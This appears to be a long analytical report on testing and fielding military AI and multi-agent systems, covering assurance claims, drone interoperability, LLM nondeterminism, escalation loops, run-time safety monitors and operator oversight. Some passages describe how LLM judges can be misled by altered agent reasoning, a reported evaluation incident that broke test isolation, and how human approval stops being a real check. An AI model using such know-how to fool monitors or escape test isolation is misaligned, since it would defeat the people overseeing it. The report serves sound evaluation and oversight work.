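This conclusion is too strong. The ten results came from other models and tasks, whose noise nobody measured, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy present the comparison as motivation, not as a verdict on those designs. When they ran 30 tasks from an airline benchmark, the gaps between equivalent arrangements were close to zero. The 12-point figure also depends on the sample size. It is the upper end of an interval based on 200 comparisons, and four times as many would make the interval about half as wide.

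The study shows that a single round of 100 tasks can make a useless change look valuable, so testers need more runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that detecting a 15-point improvement on their benchmark takes about 110 tasks, each tried with both arrangements, while detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 1,000. The larger comparison would involve about 2,000 trials, or 200 days at ten live trials a day, so testers would have to run most of it in simulation.

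### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security incident that occurred while it was evaluating a model and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own cybersecurity evaluations. Richard and colleagues group these incidents together and regard both disclosures as symptoms of a wider problem, which is that AI testing is still largely ad hoc and lacks grounding in standards or engineering principles.

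An incident of this kind gives military testers a reason to check that a test is really isolated. If a test plan treats agents as separate from each other or from outside systems, testers need to look for channels that connect them, including unintended ones. Testing one agent at a time cannot reveal channels between agents. But the disclosures concerned cyber capabilities, not military planning. They do not show how often other agents would cause such incidents, or that a planning team with narrower access would do the same.

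### Claims that testers might still support

Developers usually argue for a system's acceptance with an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part of the case for agents, because a sound test result may no longer apply to the system in service. They conclude that public methods cannot support a broad claim such as "the planning system is reliable", and they propose ten narrower claims that testers could support if the methods mature.

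| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded role and operating conditions | Scenarios sampled from a declared set of missions and conditions | An enemy can create conditions outside the set |
| Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps | Full records of actions and a standard for judging each step | Many tasks have no agreed correct sequence |
| The system checks critical actions against rules before carrying them out | Proof or tests that the checker blocks violations | Few mission goals translate into exact rules |
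| Testers can separate changed behaviour from noise | Many runs from the same starting state | Average success can hide unstable cases |
| Testers can find the cause of a change | Logs, replays and trials with altered memories | Logs show what happened, not always why |
| A correction reaches every copy of a wrong fact in time | Timed tests across agents, summaries and sessions | Damage may occur before the last copy changes |
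| Testers can measure how the team departs from tests of its members | The same scenarios with different wiring and models | The number of combinations grows quickly |
| Testers can observe messages between agents | Recorded messages, and trials with distorted ones | Free text has no complete specification |
| Testers can trace an error through the team | Known faults planted at each handover | A plausible falsehood can pass every format check |
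| Testers can detect unexpected capabilities or goals | Measures of behaviour in joint tests and in service | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The claims become useful when they are specific. For the ships, the first claim might be that the team of agents plans supply for up to three ships over 48 hours, with working data links, and has no part in choosing targets. Testers can then tell whether a scenario falls within the claim. Makers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for. Richard and colleagues warn that this method may transfer badly to military systems, because roads and weather are much easier to list in advance than an opponent's actions.

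Rules enforced by software are among the more practical options. For example, the orchestrator could be programmed not to send the commander any plan that requires a ship to exceed 30 knots. This check would have stopped the contradictory plan, and engineers can test it as they would conventional software. It would not have detected that the drone left too early unless someone had also written a rule for that.

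Testers can plant faults to learn how errors spread through a team of agents. Suppose they insert 100 false reports at the first of three handovers, and each agent catches 30% of the errors it receives. If the agents catch errors independently, about 34 false reports (100 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) reach the commander. If all three run on the same model and recognise the same 30, 70 get through. Testers can therefore also use the number that arrives to judge whether extra agents add any real checking. They could take their faults from the 14 types that Cemri and colleagues listed, although the test would then omit any type not on the list.

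Many evaluations now use a second language model to judge the agents' recorded steps, because people cannot read them all. Richard and colleagues consider such judges suitable for sorting cases but not for certification. In one study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. An enemy who can influence what the agents write could therefore also influence the judge's verdict.

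Some evidence about a team of agents stops being valid when the team changes. Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Richard and colleagues adopt this view, under which a new agent's own certificate is not enough and testers have to reassess the whole team. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents built on the same foundation model can fail together. They recommend combining simulation, observation, benchmarks and deliberate attacks, since no single method covers all the failures. Richard and colleagues want any uncertainty that remains after testing to have a named owner and a date or event after which the evidence expires.

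None of the ten claims covers the operator. Richard and colleagues leave human supervision for later research because studying it requires experiments with people and a stable measure of what the agents normally do. This omission is serious for Agent Network because its main safeguard is the commander's decision. Approval rates will not show whether this supervision works, since they rise both when the agents improve and when approval becomes routine. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. A navy could also slip plans with known faults, such as one that requires a warship to sail at 54 knots, into exercises and count how many the commander approves.

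## When separately built systems meet in the field

Programme managers test the system they have to deliver, and often nobody is responsible for testing how it behaves alongside somebody else's. Those systems may still end up operating together, as when a commander launches whichever two drones are on hand or an ally's ship joins a group for a week. An armed force can order its own suppliers to test their products together, but it has to negotiate joint tests with allies, and an enemy will not take part in them.

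### Two drones and one target

*Lessons in Learning* (2025), Josh Wallin's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, begins with a hypothetical case set in 2035. A surveillance drone at 5,000 metres spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees. A commander sends two loitering munitions, drones that can wait over an area before diving on a target. They come from different manufacturers because nothing else is available. One classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, but the other classifies it, with high certainty, as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from consulting an operator, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

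Wallin considers several ways to settle the disagreement. The drones could follow the surveillance drone's original assessment, since that drone may have the best sensors. They could call off the strike if either has doubts, or each could act on its own logic. He does not pick one, and the best choice depends on which mistake a commander fears more. Suppose each munition mislabels 5% of vehicles and their errors are independent.

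| Rules in the two drones | Friendly vehicle attacked | Tank attacked by both | Tank attacked by one | Tank not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold fire if they disagree | 0.25% | 90.25% | 0% | 9.75% |
| Each acts on its own label | 9.75% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| The first holds fire if they disagree, the second acts on its own label | 5% | 90.25% | 4.75% | 5% |

A commander could reasonably choose either of the first two rows, but nobody would choose the third, in which a friendly vehicle is 20 times as likely to be attacked as in the first and a tank sometimes faces only half the planned strike. The third row arises because each manufacturer chose a sensible rule without knowing the other's.

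The scenario is fictional and does not show how often such disagreements occur. The collision between two manufacturers' drone boats off California in July 2025 suggests that the general problem is real, although the cause of the collision remains unclear. Wallin divides conflicts between autonomous systems into two classes, both with features that conflicts between crewed platforms lack. He also uses case studies of US military systems, some of which worked together and some of which did not, to illustrate a continuum that classifies systems by how well they can work together (interoperability).

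### Standards for behaviour

Existing technical standards mostly cover interfaces, which determine how machines exchange messages. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack* describes one example, the US Air Force's standard for uncrewed jets. In the online magazine War on the Rocks in November 2025, industry authors with a declared commercial interest cite USB as a model because it let devices from many manufacturers share data and power through one connector.

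The two drones could share their labels perfectly and still disagree about the tank, so an interface standard would not have been enough. Wallin therefore proposes behavioural standards, which would specify how systems should act around each other, for example how they keep their movements and fire out of each other's way. These would be the machine equivalent of the procedures that human operators learn. According to CNAS's announcement of the report (2025), crews can fall back on intuition and informal communication, but engineers have to program any coordination between autonomous systems in advance.

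Suppose one company's drones always turn right to avoid a head-on collision and another's always turn left. Each company tests its drones against each other, and they pass safely. When a drone from the first company meets one from the second, both swerve towards the same side and collide. A shared standard requiring every drone to turn right would prevent this, whereas a data link that only gives each drone the other's position would not.

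Standards also reduce testing. If 30 allied countries each field three types of autonomous system, the 90 types form 4,005 pairs, but testing each type once against a common standard takes only 90 tests. This reduction applies only to encounters that the standard's writers foresaw, so testers would still have to try some pairs together. According to an older National Academies study, interoperability in general requires testing, certification, control of software versions and training as well as standards.

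CNAS recommends that the services put someone in charge of interoperability and link programmes early if their products appear in the same operational plans. Test authorities would then certify that the products are compatible. CNAS also recommends common simulation tools, reasoning that companies which develop against the same simulator will tend to build compatible systems even without direct coordination. But an error in the simulator could mislead every company at once, so live trials remain necessary.

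### Allies with the same model

*Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes how two allies' systems could make different decisions without any hacking or fault, even if the allies installed the same model and expected the same decisions. In its example, two uncrewed systems run the same approved software, which has to receive the result of a check before it recommends passing a sensor track to another system. One gets the result in time. The other is busier, reaches its time limit without the result and follows a fallback procedure.

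For example, the check might normally take 1.8 seconds, with a limit of 2 seconds. A processor slowed by heat to 80% of its usual speed would take 2.25 seconds and miss the limit. This causes some delay if the fallback is to ask a person, but if the system instead passes the track on unchecked, one ally's computer has sent unverified data. The article reports no case of this happening and presents it as an engineering risk to test for.

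Small numerical differences can also change a model's output. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one language model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times. It set the model to choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) every time, which should in theory produce the same text. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 runs began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

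The cause was rounding combined with server load. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 from left to right, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests in batches, and it may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two words with almost equal scores the model picks, and every later word depends on the ones before it.

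The researchers replaced the routines responsible with versions that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The new routines also do not guarantee the same output on different processors or software versions, and allied forces would often have different ones.

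The experiment concerned text, not weapons, and both birthplaces are correct because Queens is part of New York City. A classifier that gives each track a single score would probably be less sensitive to rounding differences. On the three ships, such a difference would change an engagement only if a score were almost exactly at the planner's threshold of 0.9. An agent that writes a long plan is more sensitive because one changed word can change the rest of the plan.

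The opinion article proposes that NATO and AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, test whether AI systems behave equivalently across platforms. Testers would replay the same mission inputs on each country's fielded hardware. They would vary the processor load, power limits and response times one at a time to find what causes differences in behaviour, and then together to make the test more realistic. The systems could word their outputs differently or rank two acceptable reconnaissance routes differently, but a timed-out check must never give a system a permission it did not already have. Countries could run these tests without sharing classified mission data.

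Some differences between allies are intentional. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* points out that each ally builds into its systems its own national rules on whether a machine can open fire by itself, needs human approval first or has to break off. Alliance consultation assumes that ministers and commanders have time to confer. Allies may also change their rules at different times. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and a review every year after that. An equivalence test should therefore check whether each system obeys its own country's rules, while governments settle whether those rules are compatible.

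### Opposing systems and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes, then recovered most of it almost as quickly. US regulators traced part of the fall to an automated order to sell a large number of stock-index futures. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold many of them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Prices fell, and other automated traders withdrew, leaving fewer buyers. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange helped to stop the decline. Economists still dispute how much the original order contributed, but the feedback could occur without any program malfunctioning.

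Two opposing forces could form a similar loop. Suppose Blue's software keeps 1.2 drones in the air for every Red drone it detects, and Red's keeps 0.8 for every Blue one. If Red starts with 100 drones, Blue launches 120, Red cuts back to 96, Blue cuts back to 115, and the confrontation dies down. Now suppose Red changes its figure to 0.9. Blue still launches 120, but Red responds with 108 and Blue with 130. The forces grow by 8% a round and double in about nine rounds. Blue's software hasn't changed, so its tests would give the same results as before. The loop grows if the product of the two figures is greater than 1, and each side keeps its own figure secret.

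### What wargames have found

RAND, a US research institute, used a wargame to explore this problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes its design in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at the same speed.

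They had speculated that robots might destroy only other robots, and that nobody would much care. Instead the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong says "It was a different game after that". The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, which adds a further risk because the change also affects what the machines will do. RAND judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

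The Forge, an Australian defence publication, reports the argument that autonomous weapons put fewer military personnel at risk and are therefore not escalatory. In the RAND game, that advantage disappeared once the fighting killed people.

RAND calls its study exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. Such wargames contain no real autonomous weapons, so the designers and players decide how the machines behave. They can reveal a plausible path to escalation but not how likely it is.

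Other games have used different designs. In early 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis simulations as a randomised controlled trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience and received different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. This design can isolate how uncertainty about AI affects people, but not how two automated forces affect each other. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries and concluded that nobody yet knows the answer. Escalation by AI players could come from the model, the instructions or the scenario, so it is weak evidence about fielded weapons.

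### Are military actions too slow for a flash crash?

Trading programs act in fractions of a second without human approval, whereas ships take hours to cross a region and an officer usually has to approve a strike. In the drone example, nine rounds take 90 seconds if each lasts ten seconds, but an hour and a half if an officer spends ten minutes on each. The slower pace leaves time for the governments to telephone each other. Accidental or inadvertent escalation into open conflict has been somewhat rare, according to an article in War on the Rocks, which gives some support for this view.

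The same article argues that several factors put the United States and China at higher risk, and the historical record comes mostly from forces in which people made the decisions. The objection is also weaker at short range, because two groups of drones 10 km apart, each flying towards the other at 50 metres per second, would meet in 100 seconds. Slowness is therefore a good defence against an automated slide into a major campaign, but it does little to prevent a clash between drones that are already close together. Even a small clash can kill people, and the governments involved would then have to keep it from escalating.

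Markets also have safeguards. An exchange can halt all trading, and after the 2010 crash the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Opposing armed forces have no equivalent, because no authority can make both sides pause and a missile strike cannot be undone.

### Rules where joint tests are impossible

Blue can still simulate an encounter with Red over a range of assumptions. With Blue's figure at 1.2, the number of drones grows whenever Red's is above 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83. Blue can then identify which Red responses would be dangerous, but not whether Red will choose them. Blue could also cap its own force at 150 drones unless a commander orders more. It can adopt this cap without Red's agreement and test it alone, but Red may then outnumber Blue.

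Limiting both sides' systems requires rules that both accept. CNAS (2024) recommends extending existing US-Chinese agreements to uncrewed systems and setting standard signals for them. It also suggests areas closed to armed uncrewed systems, a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons, and a way to announce that a system is out of control. If the other side believes the announcement, it could treat an approaching drone as a malfunction instead of an attack. If China does not agree, the United States could adopt some of the measures on its own.

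Such rules may work best before a crisis. Breaking Defense (2024) describes an exercise in which experts simulated a confrontation in the South China Sea set six years in the future. A US carrier group supported the Philippines, and both superpowers had large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. Many were remotely controlled, which limits what operators can perceive even when the link works. CNAS concludes from scenario exercises that confidence-building measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, but that uncrewed systems could help stabilise one. One possible reason is that a government can lose a drone without having to answer for a death.

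## Keeping the system within limits in service

Some harmful behaviour will remain after testing, so a force that fields the system has to limit the harm it can do. Simple software can intervene at the last moment to prevent a crash into the ground, but the safeguard on a decision to fire is usually a person. Someone also has to set the conditions in which the system may operate and decide which later changes require retesting.

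### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor leaves a complex controller in charge until just before the controller would break a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an arrangement with three main parts:

- The complex controller does the work. It can be a pilot, a neural network or any program too complicated to verify fully.
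- The backup controller performs a simple manoeuvre that engineers can verify, such as stopping or climbing.
- The switching rule determines which of the two controls the vehicle.

Under this rule, the system calculates where the complex controller's command would take the vehicle by the next check, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a safe state, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it can still work.

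Suppose a drone boat is heading for a pier at 15 metres per second. It can slow down by 1.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 15² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 75 metres to stop. The monitor checks once a second. At 95 metres from the pier, one more second at full speed would leave 80 metres, which is enough, so the boat continues. At 80 metres, another second would leave only 65, so the monitor applies full reverse and the boat stops 5 metres short of the pier.

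The rule works the same way for any complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore replace the controller without verifying the monitor again. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this approach the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until someone can prove enough about neural networks directly.

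The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. If weed on the hull or a heavy load cuts the boat's deceleration to 1.2 metres per second squared, it needs 94 metres to stop. The monitor still starts braking only 80 metres from the pier, so the boat hits it at almost 6 metres per second.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16s in 2014. It contains no machine learning, and the complex controller it monitors is the pilot. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict the path of a recovery from the aircraft's current position. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

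In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

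In 1995, researchers had pilots fly at the ground from various angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic recovery would annoy an alert pilot. The designers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. One pilot warned that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In an evaluation, a system for light aircraft achieved a protection rate of 98.5% but would have taken over needlessly on more than 30% of flights.

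The F-16 version had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to the kind of accident the system prevents.

### When one monitor defeats another

The Air Force also developed Auto ACAS, a system that prevents collisions between aircraft by choosing among nine escape manoeuvres. Auto ACAS and the ground monitor can work against each other. If another fighter approaches from slightly above while an F-16 is flying low, Auto ACAS may choose a dive. The ground monitor then detects the terrain and pulls the F-16 up into the other fighter's path. The failure results from the interaction between the two safety devices, since each did what its designers specified.

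One solution is to combine separate collision avoidance systems into one. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) rejects escape manoeuvres that would fly the aircraft into the ground before it chooses one. Hobbs and colleagues say that integration gives better manoeuvres than separate systems, but greatly increases cost and development time. Auto ICAS passed flight tests in 2017. The Air Force Research Laboratory later reported that it was ready for service except that it lacked a data link fast and secure enough for aircraft to share their positions.

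The easier solution keeps the monitors separate and adds a priority rule. The experimental Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, for example, deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify each monitor alone, but a lower-priority monitor can no longer guarantee that the system stays within its limit.

For example, an aircraft might be flying at 200 metres per second towards a geofence, the boundary of airspace it must not enter. A turn banked at 70 degrees has a radius of about 1,500 metres, so the fence monitor has to start the turn at least that far away. If the ground monitor takes control 2,000 metres from the fence and pulls up for five seconds, only 1,000 metres remain when the turn begins, and the aircraft crosses the fence by about 500 metres. Engineers could prevent this by starting every turn 1,000 metres earlier. In a training area 20 km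 wide, the extra margin on both sides would take up a tenth of the width.

Sometimes one backup manoeuvre can respect several limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of such a design in September 2024 on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that earlier flew with AI pilots. The backup was a turn at constant height, which kept the aircraft away from a geofence without taking it through an altitude floor or ceiling. Pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, but in all 14 tests the monitor kept the aircraft within the geofence and altitude limits that applied. The g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft responded differently from the simplified model.

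A human pilot flew every test, so the results do not show how an AI pilot would behave under the monitor. The monitor also did not have to avoid other aircraft. If another aircraft were in the path of the turn, the backup manoeuvre would no longer be safe.

### The operator as part of the system

The three ships cannot rely on this kind of monitor to protect friendly aircraft. Auto GCAS has reliable data on where the ground is, but the ships have no equally reliable source for an aircraft's identity. They also lack a safe backup, because holding fire can let a missile through. Simple software can still block a launch into a corridor reserved for returning aircraft, or a launch based on an expired label, but the operator has to catch the remaining errors.

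Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that testers should treat the operator as a component of the system. Many designs rely on a person to correct the machine's mistakes, but testers rarely check effectively whether the person does so. They also often ignore the possibility that the person will overrule a correct answer.

Both effects can reverse a comparison between two AI components. For example, one classifier might be wrong 5% of the time but give operators so little information that they catch only 20% of its errors. Another might be wrong 10% of the time, but operators catch 70% of its errors. Operators also overrule 1% of each classifier's correct answers. The final error rate is then 4% + 0.95%, or about 5%, with the more accurate classifier and 3% + 0.9%, or about 4%, with the less accurate one.

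Operators fail to catch errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured this in a simulated flight task in 1999. When a computer aid failed to report an event, participants using the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were students, so the figures may not apply to trained crews. However, Patriot's operators also relied too much on their software in 2003.

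Operators can also lose situation awareness, meaning their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An operator who only approves the planner's proposals has little reason to follow every aircraft. If the planner fails, the operator first has to work out which tracks are which.

The number of systems one person can supervise depends on how often each needs attention and for how long. If a drone runs unaided for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of an operator's time, one operator can handle at most (100 + 20) ÷ 20 = 6 drones. This assumes the requests arrive evenly. If all six drones meet the same jammer and ask for help together, the last one waits 100 seconds.

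### How approval stops being a check

The same limit applies to approvals on the ships. An operator might need 20 seconds to check a proposed engagement against the raw radar picture. In a quiet period, 200 tracks arrive over 14 minutes, and 20 of them are hostile. With a 5% error rate, the classifiers label 28 tracks hostile, including nine friendly aircraft. Checking all 28 takes just over nine minutes, so the operator has time to refuse the nine wrong proposals.

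During a heavy attack, 200 tracks arrive in four minutes, and the shorter radar dwells raise the error rate to 20%. Even if the number of hostile aircraft stays at 20, the planner now proposes 52 engagements, 36 of them against friendly aircraft. The operator has time to check only 12. If those 12 are typical, the operator catches about eight of the errors. Approving the other 40 proposals would send interceptors at about 28 friendly aircraft, while refusing them would leave about 12 of the 16 correctly identified hostile aircraft without an interceptor.

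The operator, the console and the training were the same in both periods. A log that records only approvals would show a human decision before every launch, although most decisions in the second period involved no check. The classifiers' error rate rose fourfold, while mistaken launches rose from none to 28.

The console's designer also has to choose what the system does when the operator does nothing. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) gives the example of a command-and-control system that takes no further action without a decision by the commander. That default is sound for most uses, but when a missile is approaching a ship, it means the system will not stop the missile if the operator is too overloaded to respond.

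### Testing people and machines together

Human-factors testers combine objective measures, such as eye tracking, with operators' reports of fatigue and overload. For the ships, the most direct measures would be the share of planted errors that operators catch, the share of correct proposals they refuse, and the time they take, each measured at several workloads.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough participants. AI components may need thousands of test cases, but Helmer and colleagues estimate that a test team can recruit at best tens of people for most systems. If 12 of 20 operators catch a planted error, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Each operator can face several planted errors, but those who meet one every few minutes will start looking for them, whereas errors in service may be rare enough for attention to fade. Helmer and colleagues see no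 validated way yet to replace human operators with simulated ones.

These limits make human trials better at finding large failures than at measuring small ones. A trial with 20 operators would easily reveal the difference between the ships' quiet and heavy periods, but it would not show whether a new screen layout raises the catch rate from 60% to 65%.

### The decision to field

In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) treat the safety case as the basis for approving uncrewed vessels that use AI. A safety case is the developer's structured argument that a system is safe. They expect most such vessels to switch between autonomous and remote control for now, and recommend widening the vessels' operating limits gradually as evidence accumulates.

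The method adapts existing safety standards using a 2024 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The report distinguishes AI that can make automated decisions in a safety-related system from AI that cannot. The ships' classifiers would probably fall into the second category because an operator approves each launch. But if approval becomes routine, they effectively belong in the first, which is a reason to include the operator's workload in the safety case.

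Operating limits are most useful when the crew or the software can tell that the system is about to exceed one. The ships' limits might look like this, with invented values based on the earlier tests.

| Operating limit | Evidence for it | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve aircraft in the shared picture | Joint trials stopped at twelve | Each ship defends itself |
| Link delay of 3 seconds | Simulated defences failed above 3.25 seconds | Ships stop firing on each other's tracks |
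| Radar dwell of at least 40 milliseconds | Training tracks had no shorter dwells | The screen marks the label as unreliable |
| Three proposals a minute per operator | Each check takes 20 seconds | A second operator takes half of them |
| Software versions tested together | Joint tests of that combination | The updated ship only receives data |

Each response also needs a test, because the response changes the system. For example, if all three ships start defending themselves at the same moment, two may fire at the same attacker.

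A navy can release the system in stages. At first the classifiers could run in shadow mode, labeling real tracks without anyone acting on the labels. At 500 friendly aircraft a day, 60 days would provide 30,000 tracks. If three classifiers each had a 5% error rate and erred independently, all three would be wrong on about four of those tracks, so a count of 400 would reveal a serious shared error. Shadow mode cannot test the closed loop because the labels do not affect the radar dwell. The next stage could let the planner control the radars while the interceptors stay locked. The navy would allow launches, within the narrowest limits, only after that stage.

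### What to retest after a change

Retesting everything after each update would take too long, so engineers can use the map of what each part sends to the others to decide what to retest. They can test the changed part, then the parts that receive its output, then any closed loop that contains it.

| Change | Smallest sensible retest |
|---|---|
| One ship's classifier is retrained | The classifier alone, its joint errors with the other two, and the planner's response to its confidence scores |
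| The planner uses shorter radar dwells | All three classifiers on tracks with those dwells, then the whole loop |
| The console shows labels differently | Operators with planted errors at high workload |
| A new ship joins the group | The assembled system, including the new ship's data link |
| An uncrewed aircraft carries a heavier load | The run-time monitor's prediction of the backup manoeuvre |

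The heavier load is easy to overlook because no software has changed. Retraining the autopilot, by contrast, leaves the monitor's guarantee intact, although the aircraft may still do its job badly within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the complex controller.

### Watching for drift and keeping records

Drift is a gradual change in a component's inputs or errors after fielding. Suppose the ships see 1,000 tracks a day, of which 100 are hostile. A classifier with a 5% error rate labels about 140 of them hostile, with a standard deviation of about 11. An alarm set at 173, three standard deviations above the average, would almost never sound by chance. If the error rate on friendly aircraft doubled to 10%, the count would rise to about 185 and set off the alarm.

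The alarm cannot distinguish drift from a real increase in enemy aircraft, since 140 hostile aircraft and an unchanged classifier would give a count of 176. The navy's own flights provide a better check because the navy knows they are all friendly. Comparing the three ships is less reliable because their classifiers will still agree if they all misclassify a new type of helicopter.

When something goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what each part received and did. Assaad and Hepworth recommend keeping records, logs and key decisions from every phase of a system's life. Auto GCAS records data whenever it activates. The ships' logs should include software versions, the time each message left and arrived, what the operator's screen showed, any intervention by a monitor, and the state of the identification equipment.

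An inaccurate clock can make such a log misleading. In the stale-label scenario, ship B corrected its label at 4 seconds and ship A fired at 7. If A's clock was four seconds behind, its log would put the launch at 3 seconds, before the correction. If A also failed to log incoming messages, investigators would blame B's classifier and miss the planner's failure to recheck the label. A navy can find such problems before an accident by asking engineers to reconstruct an exercise from the logs alone.

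### British and American requirements

Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, which the Ministry of Defence introduced in November 2024. Barker and colleagues describe it as a set of high-level requirements for governance, ethics and safety. The ministry's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-056, calls for a safety case and refers engineers to STPA for complex systems, but it does not mention AI. Barker and colleagues think practical methods for deriving safety requirements for AI components are underdeveloped, so each project still has to work out much of the detail.

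American rules focus more on weapons and specific approvals. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Any change after operational testing requires checks that safety features still work. The December 2024 operational test manual also requires testing AI models together with the components around them.

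The directive does not require senior review for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The three ships would probably qualify for this exemption because an operator approves every engagement. Their exemption would depend on an approval step that stops working as a check in a heavy attack. A British safety case could expose this problem only if it covered the operator's workload.

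The American text is also less settled. In June 2026 the president ordered an update by September, with yearly reviews to follow. A weapon that takes several years to develop may therefore have to meet different rules at its second review than at its first.

### Do limits remove the advantage?

Armed forces want AI partly because it can act faster than people and operate a machine closer to its limits. A monitor that intervenes too early, or an operator who needs 20 seconds for each decision, can remove those advantages. Singletary and colleagues similarly consider conventional monitors, which switch abruptly to a cautious manoeuvre, too restrictive for demanding flight.

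Their monitor instead gradually mixes the pilot's commands with the backup's. The backup's share of control is *e*^(−*βh*), where *h* is the remaining safety margin and *β* is a setting engineers choose. At the limit, *h* is zero and the backup has full control. At a margin of 1, the backup has 37% of control if *β* is 1, but 5% if *β* is 3.

This reduces the conflict between safety and performance but doesn't remove it. The monitor began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. Singletary, the lead author, also runs a company that develops such monitors, so independent tests would be valuable.

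Auto GCAS shows that a limit can have very little downside when engineers can measure the danger precisely and the backup works quickly. With limits, a force can even use AI sooner, because it can try an unproven controller on a real aircraft without trusting the controller to avoid the ground.

The objection is harder to answer for the ships, where the limits protect against mistaken identity. An enemy who learns that the joint defence is limited to twelve aircraft will send more. A commander may then reasonably choose to exceed the limit, just as an F-16 pilot can select a smaller margin or turn the monitor off. The navy should decide beforehand who may do this, rehearse it, and tell the commander what is known about the system beyond the limit, including whether any trial has involved more than twelve aircraft.
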